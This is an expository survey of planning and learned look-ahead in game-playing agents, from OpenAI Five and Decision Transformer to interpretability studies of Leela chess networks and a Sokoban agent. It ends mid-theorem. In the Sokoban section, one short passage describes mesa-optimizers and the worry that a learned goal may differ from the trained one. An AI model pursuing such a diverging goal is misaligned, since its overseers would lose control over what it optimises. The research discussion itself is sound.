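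OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test. It also received all the visible information at once, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the difference but doubt that it biased the comparison much. Some of OpenAI Five's success in fights may still come from reflexes and perfect attention.

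Vinyals and colleagues criticise OpenAI Five for playing a simplified game. The game included only 17 of 117 heroes, excluded items that let a player control several units, and left purchases to hand-written scripts. Berner and colleagues reply that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower, and that they stopped replacing scripts once the agent was already superhuman. The result with 80 heroes is encouraging but covers only early training, when the agent was far below its final level.

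AlphaStar's weak point is that, like the first AlphaGo, it imitated human players, who presumably planned ahead. OpenAI Five used human games only to vary the items in training, but people wrote its purchasing scripts and chose its rewards. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) relied less on such help in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy for a smaller strategy game with hidden information by plain self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

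Neither of the 2019 systems was shown to be hard to exploit. In the Arena, 29 teams shared 42 wins over OpenAI Five, so at least one team beat it more than once. AlphaStar's opponents did not know that they were playing it, and Vinyals and colleagues say their test does not measure how it would do against people who could study it over many games. KataGo also looked superhuman until someone trained an adversary that beat it.

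### Future events in OpenAI Five's memory

A program without search can still contain information about the future. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for such information in the LSTM's internal state. They trained small extra networks, called decoders, to predict events such as the destruction of a particular tower from that state. The target was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier timestep, so an event a minute away had a target of about 0.61. Training the decoders did not alter the agent, so it could not have caused the agent to store this information.

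The decoders could often predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was in position to carry it out. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base until an enemy hero came to defend it. Decoders worked better on later versions of the agent than on early ones.

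Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning, but it proves only the weaker claim that the internal state contains enough information to predict the events. Five heroes walking up the middle of the map are probably about to attack something there, and a spectator could guess that too. The study does not compare its decoders with ones that receive only the observations, so it's unclear how much the agent's own processing adds.

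The agent may also hold information that it doesn't use. To show that a predicted attack guides the heroes, an experimenter would have to change the part of the internal state that encodes the prediction and see whether the heroes go somewhere else. Raiman and colleagues report no such intervention, though researchers have since intervened on chess and Sokoban networks and found learned look-ahead. Even a successful intervention might reveal only an intention, because the decoders predict what will happen if the agent carries on as usual. To choose by foresight, the agent would also have to compare that in some way with what would happen if it acted differently.

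### Stratego with and without search

Stratego is a slower game with far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind (2022) argued that game tree search did not scale well enough for Stratego, and its own player, DeepNash, plays without it (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*).

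A predictable Stratego player is easy to beat, so DeepNash aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each option a third of the time. Plain self-play tends to circle the equilibrium, so the training changes the reward for an action a to

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and η is 0.2. (The opponent's matching term has the opposite sign.) If the reference plays rock a third of the time and the agent now plays it 90% of the time, rock costs it 0.2 × log 2.7, or about 0.2. An option that it has almost abandoned earns a bonus. This damps the swings until the policy settles. The settled policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In theory, the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

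DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and placed third in its all-time ranking. It also learned to bluff. In one game it chased a strong piece with a Scout, as if the Scout were its highest piece. The opponent sent a Spy, which can capture the highest piece, and lost it to the Scout. DeepNash did this without an explicit model of what the opponent believed. It had some help, including an input listing the ranks each enemy piece could still have under the rules, and a final filter that removed improbable moves and obvious mistakes.

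The strongest Stratego program since then again uses search. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which trains a policy and value network by self-play, then a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples several possible arrangements of those pieces, plays out candidate moves under each, and uses the results to adjust its policy for that one decision. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

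Sokota and colleagues also developed a better method of self-play, so search does not explain all of the improvement over DeepNash. Ataraxos still arranges its 40 pieces at the start without search, taking the arrangement directly from a network.

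## Agents trained on recorded play, from Decision Transformer to Gato

AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games and became much stronger by playing new ones. Other agents learn only from a fixed collection of recorded play, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. Much of that play may be bad, and plain imitation copies the bad moves along with the good ones. Q-learning can in principle improve on the recorded players, but it tends to overvalue actions that rarely appear in the records, and it can't correct those estimates by trying the actions. Another approach treats choosing actions as sequence prediction, the task language models are trained on.

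### Asking for a score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, write each recorded game as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Decision Transformer represents each step of recorded play by a state, an action and the return-to-go R, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the game. A transformer receives the most recent steps (30 in most of the Atari games) and learns to predict each action from what came before it. In effect, it learns what players typically did in a situation when they went on to earn a given total.

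To use the network, a person picks a target return. The program feeds the target in with the first state, carries out the predicted action, subtracts the reward from the target, and repeats. If the target is 20 points and the first action earns 3, the next return-to-go is 17. The same network can play well or badly depending on the target. In Pong, its scores matched the targets almost perfectly over a wide range.

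Decision Transformer receives the outcome and predicts the action, whereas an action-value network predicts the outcome of a given action. Decision Transformer does not predict the next state. Chen, Lu and colleagues tried adding that prediction to the training, but it did not improve performance.

### A version that predicts and plans

The Trajectory Transformer, from the same month, does predict states. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, train it on states, actions and rewards, and plan with it by beam search. The network generates many continuations one step at a time, and the program keeps only the few with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and estimated reward to come. The agent carries out the first action of the best continuation and searches again.

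The Trajectory Transformer's predictions of a simulated humanoid's movements still looked right after 100 steps, while a standard model's went wrong within a few dozen. But this accuracy helped surprisingly little on nine sets of records from D4RL, a benchmark in which simulated bodies learn to run. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 and Decision Transformer 74.7. With a different way of dividing numbers into tokens, the Trajectory Transformer averaged only 72.6. Its search could also take several seconds per action.

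### Against Q-learning and imitation

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared Decision Transformer mainly with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions. For Atari, each method learned from 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of a DQN agent's training experience. The Atari scores below are human-normalised.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
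|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL running tasks, average | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 |
| Key-to-Door, success rate | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

The largest difference between Decision Transformer and Q-learning is in Key-to-Door. The agent picks up a key in one room, crosses an empty room, and reaches a door in a third, where it gets a reward only if it has the key. Q-learning has to pass that reward back one step at a time. The return-to-go marks every step of a successful game as leading to success, including picking up the key, so Decision Transformer could learn from 10,000 games of random play. In one running task, Chen, Lu and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of each recorded run. CQL's score fell from 111 to 9, while Decision Transformer's barely changed.

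Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on the running tasks is less secure. Janner and colleagues report an average of 77.6 for CQL on a version of the same nine tasks, which would put CQL ahead.

Much of Decision Transformer's success may also come from finding the good games and copying them. On eight D4RL datasets, imitating only the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. But on the much smaller Atari datasets, selective imitation scored only 2.5 in Pong, so Decision Transformer must have learned from the weaker games there too.

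The transformer itself is often unnecessary. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small network given only the current state and a target return matches Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL running tasks. In Atari, however, earlier steps matter. Without them as input, Decision Transformer's Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5.

### When a high score was luck

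Asking for a high return can lead to very poor choices when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose action A always gives a return of 6, while action B gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its mean return is 1. The records contain 1,000 games, 500 with each action.

| Action | Games that paid 0 | Games that paid 6 | Games that paid 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 450 | 0 | 50 |

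The player chose B in every recorded game that scored 10. An agent with a target of 10 therefore always chooses B and scores 1 on average, when it could have averaged 6. More records would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula for what such an agent learns:

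π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

β is the probability that the recorded players chose action a in state s, and g is the target return. For B and a target of 10, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The network has made no error of prediction, since the players who got 10 really did choose B. But a good decision depends on what usually follows from B, including the 450 games that paid nothing.

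A target of 6 would solve the problem here, if someone knew to ask for it. In other cases no target works. Suppose a game can only be won or lost, and a good move wins 90% of the time, but the recorded players chose it in only 10% of games. In the rest, they chose a bad move that wins 10% of the time. In 1,000 games, each move produces 90 wins. An agent that aims for a win will therefore choose each move half the time and win 50% of its games, although always choosing the good move would win 90%.

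That is still much better than the recorded players, who won 18%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that imitating successes gives a cautious improvement when the criterion for success matches what the agent is supposed to maximise. The serious failures come from a mismatch between the two, as when success means getting 10 but the aim is a high average.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short of its target:

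shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

ε is the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, α is the share of recorded games that reached the target, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point. In a ten-step game with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If nothing is random, it is zero, provided that some recorded games reached the target.

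Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that the common benchmarks contain too little randomness to reveal this weakness, so they built tests with more. In a gambling task where a safe action always pays 1, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 and CQL averaged 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, Decision Transformer won at most 57% of games and CQL won 70%. Training Decision Transformer on twenty times as many recorded games of the puzzle made no difference.

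Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded games into groups so that knowing a game's group does not help predict how the environment will respond to an action. It then labels each game with an estimate of its group's average return instead of the game's own return. In the toy case, the games with B would all be labeled 1 and the games with A labeled 6, so 6 becomes the highest return to ask for. ESPER got the full return of 1 in the gambling task and won 81% of games in 2048.

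To form the groups, ESPER has to train a network that predicts the next state. This network is a world model, although the agent does not use it while playing. Paster and colleagues warn that the method may fail where a good world model is too hard to learn. In the gambling task, Q-learning avoids overrating actions that succeeded by luck without needing a world model, because it averages over the lucky and unlucky results of each action.

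### Combining parts of different games

Return conditioning also has trouble when the best plan combines parts of several recorded games. Suppose one player walks from the entrance of a maze to a hall and then into a dead end, scoring 0. Another starts at a side door, passes through the same hall and finds a treasure, scoring 1. Q-learning can join the first half of one route to the second half of the other, since it learns that the hall is valuable and passes that value back to the entrance. Decision Transformer labels each step with the return of the game it came from. No game from the entrance scored 1, so the records contain no example of what to do there when the target is 1.

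Researchers call this joining of routes "stitching". AntMaze tests it with a simulated four-legged robot that gets a reward only at the goal. Janner and colleagues list Decision Transformer's score as 0 on all four datasets from the medium and large mazes. An offline form of Q-learning scored between 40 and 71. The Trajectory Transformer scored between 60 and 100 when it used the values from that Q-learning method to guide its beam search. Planning improved the results here, but it relied on Q-learning's values.

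A longer memory can make stitching harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested agents that move a point around a wall. On the easier of two versions, a small network without history did almost as well as methods that learn values, while Decision Transformer failed completely. Decision Transformer's input included the whole route so far, and every recorded route from that starting area passed the turn to the goal without taking it. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) proves that, under an assumption about how Decision Transformer handles unfamiliar sequences, it cannot stitch reliably from some records, however long its history.

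*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) therefore varies the length of the history, shortening it when the play so far has been poor. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, which uses a learned value function to relabel the returns in the records. *ACT* (2023) replaces the target return with an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the usual choice. These fixes bring back some of the value learning that Decision Transformer was meant to avoid. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still calls stitching the method's central limitation.

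### One network for 41 games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network with 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games. The network learned from 4.1 billion steps of recorded play by DQN agents at every stage of their training, from beginner to expert.

A person can hardly choose a good target return at every moment of 41 different games, so the program sets it from the network's predictions. At each step the network predicts how likely each return is. The program multiplies these probabilities by a factor that favours high returns, picks a return at random from the result, and has the network predict an action to match. This makes the target high but still plausible. The method doesn't correct for luck, but Atari games involve little of it. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*,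 later improved scores in many games by setting the targets from the rewards in each game's records, with no further training.

The network's interquartile mean was 126% of the human reference, compared with 101% for the records it learned from. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. Networks that specialised in a single game were still better overall. Lee and colleagues had the resources for only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

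The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's earlier training helped it learn new games. Lee and colleagues trained it further on a small set of records from five games it had never seen, and it did better than Q-learning trained from scratch on the same records.

### Gato

DeepMind's Gato extends the idea beyond games. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe one network with 1.2 billion parameters that plays Atari, stacks blocks with a real robot arm, captions images and holds conversations. They trained it on 604 tasks by turning all the data into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Text becomes pieces of words, a picture becomes a grid of patches, and the angle of a robot's joint becomes one of 1,024 intervals.

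Gato receives observations as input but learns to predict only text and actions. It is not given a target return. Most of the recorded episodes it learns from come from specialist agents, each trained on one task by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues generally kept only the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's score and trained Gato to imitate them. To show it which task to do, they begin its input with part of a successful demonstration.

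Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but the specialists that produced the recorded play it trained on were still better.

There is less evidence that learning one task helped Gato with another. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judges that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. The Atari results support this judgment, since a version trained only on Atari beat the human score in 44 games. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network or offline reinforcement learning might close the gap with the specialists. Closer to LeCun's view, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) proposes that reusable knowledge of objects and the consequences of actions could help an agent adapt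 to new tasks.

### Agents built on language models

Many newer generalist agents start from a model that can already process text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapts one to video games, robot control, navigation and computer interfaces. Imitation alone produced a capable agent that rarely recovered from its mistakes, because the recorded demonstrations were not varied enough. According to *OmniActor* (2025), the researchers therefore added reinforcement learning in live environments. *OmniActor* also describes NaviMaster, an agent that uses reinforcement learning for both computer interfaces and physical navigation.

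Some of these agents reason in text before they act. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to play three-dimensional games. In one demonstration, a person told it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, and it reasoned that ripe tomatoes are red before walking to the red house. Nvidia's NitroGen, released a month later, maps the screen directly to controller actions, and learned to do so by imitating 40,000 hours of gameplay video.

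An agent that reasons in text can describe what an action would lead to and then choose a different action. When it does this, it is predicting consequences explicitly, even though it has no built-in search procedure.

### Language models at chess

A language model can play chess without that kind of reasoning. Ruoss and colleagues list a rating of 1,755 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from 2023. It received only the text of the moves so far and continued it with its next move, without writing any analysis first. Because it had no picture of the board, it needed some way to keep track of the pieces to play sensible moves.

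Newer models are stronger, but they reason at length before each move. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested three of these models in October at a high reasoning setting, along with their own model, Queen. Each played 32 games against engines of known strength.

| Model | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Queen | 2,697 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,201 |
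| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1,822 |

The ratings are approximate because they are based on only 32 games, and the difference from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is rough because the tests differed. On the same scale, the median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess is 2,730.

Queen joins a small language model to one of Leela's search-free networks, BT5, and adds layers that let the language model use Leela's internal activity. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained those layers on questions about positions, including positions up to eight moves ahead. The resulting model, Queen's predecessor, could determine with 99.97% accuracy which pieces would stand where after a given sequence of moves. So it could predict the next state in LeCun's sense, at least when someone supplied the moves.

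Queen then learned to explain its choices by training on examples from GPT-5.6-Sol, and improved over seven more rounds of training. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after three promising moves, another language model merged the analyses into one explanation, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish helped to filter out mistakes. The method resembles AlphaZero's training, except that Queen learns from written analysis instead of visit counts from a search. It raised Queen's rating from 1,782 to 2,697.

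Bhaskar and colleagues rated a version of Queen without the Leela network at 514 before the seven rounds, when the version with Leela stood at 1,782. They give 514 to any model that loses every game, so the figure hardly measures playing strength. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) concludes that removing Leela lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but this compares models at different stages. A version that kept Leela but skipped the questions about positions also got 514, so the language model had to learn how to use the network inside it.

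As Novaknown writes, the Queen program runs no search when it plays, but before naming its move it writes an analysis of possible moves and replies that covers 30 plies on average. It is therefore not search-free in the way that Leela's network is when it plays from a single pass. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test how much the written analysis affects the move. They rate the Leela network alone at 2,987, which is 290 points higher than Queen, even though Queen contains that network and adds the written analysis.

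## Look-ahead learned inside the network

A program that plays from a single forward pass never generates a future position, but its network might still represent future moves. Training changes the weights in whatever way improves the network's choices, and working out what happens next is one way to choose better. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the program's design whether it looks ahead, and have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

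### Three ways to examine a network

A probe is a small extra model that predicts some fact from a network's activations, like the decoders that Raiman and colleagues trained on OpenAI Five. A probe's success shows only that the activations contain the information. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on a network with random weights.

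Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on two nearly identical positions and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes, it depended on something in the copied activations. The experiment on Leela Zero's ladders used this method. A related method, ablation, sets selected activations to zero.

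The logit lens shows which move the network would output if it stopped after a middle layer. It feeds that layer's activations to the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's activations into moves.

### Future moves in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied T82, the Leela transformer that also played in DeepMind's tournament. Like Chessformer, T82 keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test which squares matter for a decision.

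To find positions where simple rules of thumb would probably fail, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three plies (the player's move, the opponent's reply and another move by the player). They kept a puzzle only if T82 gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a tiny Leela network gave each at most 10%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the continuation close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

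In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks terrible to anyone who does not see the mate.

For the patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the solution stopped working. To avoid changes that matter for obvious reasons, they chose alterations that cut the probability T82 gave the solution to below 10% but hardly affected the tiny network. Then they copied activations from the altered puzzle into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

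They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the destination of the third ply (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest drop in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

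The most important square is the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6, where the knight is about to go, in the late layers. Much of the transfer from h4 to g6 runs through one attention head, a component that passes information between squares. In 30% of the puzzles, the strongest of this head's 4,096 connections was the one between the corresponding two destination squares. Setting just that one of the network's roughly 1.5 million such connections to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

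Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues chose the heads for the piece that would move on the third ply and blocked the information those heads carry from its destination square. In the example, this would hide what the rook would attack once it reached h4. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

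A simple probe predicted the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues call their findings an existence proof. They kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with, and even the full set contains only positions with a winning tactic. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the special connection mattered less than all the other connections in the same head combined. The study also covers only the line the network chose, so it does not show whether T82 compares that line with others.

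### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on T82 to longer puzzles. Probes became less accurate for more distant moves, and at the seventh ply they were only somewhat more accurate than probes on a random network. Patching the destination square of the fifth ply affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle.

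How much a future square mattered depended heavily on the pattern of moves. The head that Jenner and colleagues found responded most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It responded to this pattern both at the start of the line and two plies later. This head also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while a different head mattered more in other puzzles.

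Cruz also examined 609 puzzles where T82 divided its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the destination square of the third ply in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Some of this increase is automatic, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering one raises others. The result still suggests that T82 represents two continuations at once and that each supports its own first move.

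*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found a similar separation in BT4. The study splits BT4's activations into features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "a square that an enemy rook defends". It then lists the 100 features that most affect each of the two highest-rated moves in a position. On average, about 13 features appeared on both lists, or 7% of all the features on either list. When BT4 clearly favoured one move, only about three did, or 1.6%. Features for one move also affected each other much more than they affected features for the other move.

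BT4 therefore seems to work on its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately, unlike Monte Carlo tree search, which uses earlier results to choose which line to extend next.

### Solutions that the network overrides

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to choose moves from T82's intermediate layers. Stopping after 12 of the 15 layers gave a rating of 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the whole network. But in some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first and the final output ranked another move above it.

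Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten ones, the solution leads to checkmate.

Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The third ply's destination again had an unusually large effect, and information passed through the same connection. A probe identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

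Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. To test this, they altered the activations near the end of the network so that reducing the opponent's threats counted for less. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The test supports their explanation, but the altered network did more than recover solutions it had already found. On a general set of puzzles, it also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. Aggressive play tends to succeed in puzzles, so making almost any cautious player bolder should raise its score. The bolder network gained 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

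The preference for safety did not come from a bad training target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. The network seems to have learned a preference that works in most positions and applied it where it doesn't. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

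BT4's missed mate in one has a similar cause. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, switching off the feature that marks White's g2 pawn made BT4 find the mate, as did removing the pawn from the board. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network failed to look ahead.

### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest case of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers generate the levels by computer and test agents on new ones, so memorised solutions don't help.

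In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent called DRC. Its network runs three recurrent layers three times before every move and keeps their activations from one move to the next. It learned only from rewards, without a search procedure or training to predict the next state. DRC solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps of training. An ordinary convolutional network solved 92%, and an agent with a built-in world model solved 84%.

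Guez and colleagues argued that planning should show in how an agent behaves, for instance in whether it benefits from extra time to compute before acting. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that showing DRC the first screen ten times before it acts improves its solve rate by 4.7%. A network that only matched positions to moves would gain nothing from seeing the same position again. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve the medium levels without extra time.

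Behaviour alone cannot show how the network uses the time, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans in its activations (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

Researchers trained probes on a Sokoban agent's network to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Together, the predictions showed the agent's intended routes for the boxes. Several routes formed at once, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate during the wait.

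Bush and colleagues then wrote new plans into the network. In levels they built with a short route and a long one, they changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the way to go. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size worked in only 28% and 4% of cases.

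### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the procedure from the weights. The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, that line up with the board. Many channels represent movement in one direction. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

Suppose that a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares to reach its target. In a simplified version, the plan forms like this:

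1. The network marks "down" on the box's square and "right" on the square just before the target.
2. Each mark spreads one square along its direction, forward from the box and backward from the target.
3. The two segments meet at the corner and form a complete route.

If a segment of a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative value. The weights that extend the route also spread this value back along it, which erases the last few steps and leaves room for another route. When two routes work, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

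To check that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory of earlier steps. The solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 channels that represent routes, but by only 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but their understanding of the weights let them get it to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

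The route-extending weights encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative values rule out pushes into walls. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model, which is close to what LeCun means by a world model. The agent falls between LeCun's two kinds of agent because its designers built it to map states directly to actions, but it learned some of a planner's abilities in training.

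Taufeeque and colleagues also present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. AI safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal might differ from the one used in training. Here the difference is small and harmless. Training penalised every step, but the values the network assigns to routes don't depend on their length. It usually picks the shorter route only because shorter routes connect first.

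DRC's design probably made planning easier to learn, because its activations have the same layout as the board and it repeats its computation before each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network and in an agent playing a version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead or a large stock of heuristics?

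The evidence from Leela could also mean that the network has learned a huge number of rules of thumb and never works anything out step by step. Suppose training taught it the motif "give up the knight beside the king, then mate with the rook on the open line". To recognise the motif, the network has to check that the rook can reach h4 and give mate there. The activations on h4 would then matter for the knight move, and a probe could identify the rook move from them. Most of the results from Jenner and colleagues would follow, even if the network never worked out the position after two plies.

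Cruz acknowledges that the tests cannot separate real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela Zero's handling of ladders shows that shortcuts can replace very long calculations. The strongest evidence for planning is that T82 uses the same head at different distances into the future and for many different puzzles. A separate rule for each motif would not explain this, but a fairly general rule about sacrifices and recaptures might.

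*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) adds a little support for specialised patterns. Litman studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes the rating it should imitate as an input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 moved the computation behind a winning fork 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper. The shift was largest for knight forks and similar for mates in one, two and three, whereas it should have been larger for longer mates if stronger play came from calculating further ahead. Maia-3 learned from human moves, so Leela may work differently.

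The Sokoban network shows that look-ahead and simple heuristics are not complete opposites. Each of its rules for extending a route is a simple local heuristic, but applied repeatedly, the rules build routes on boards the network has never seen and repair routes that fail. It is still unclear whether Leela's rules also combine in this way or whether it has to learn each motif separately.

Three kinds of evidence would help to answer it:

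- **Edited plans.** Bush and colleagues changed the plan in the Sokoban agent's activations, and the agent carried out the new one. The chess experiments mostly damage a representation and observe that the correct move becomes less likely. A stronger test would replace one represented future with another and check whether the network switches to the first move that suits it.
- **Unfamiliar material.** Researchers could teach Leela how a new piece moves using only simple positions, and then test it on tactics with that piece. A general look-ahead procedure should find some of them, while a stock of motifs would contain none.
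- **Rare short lines and common long ones.** BT4 solves fewer puzzles as mates get longer, but long mates are probably also rarer in training, so this fits either reading. If calculation is the limit, length should matter more than rarity. If motifs are the limit, rarity should matter more.

### A theorem about general agents

These experiments concern particular networks, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

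The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so δ = 0 means perfect play.

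Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

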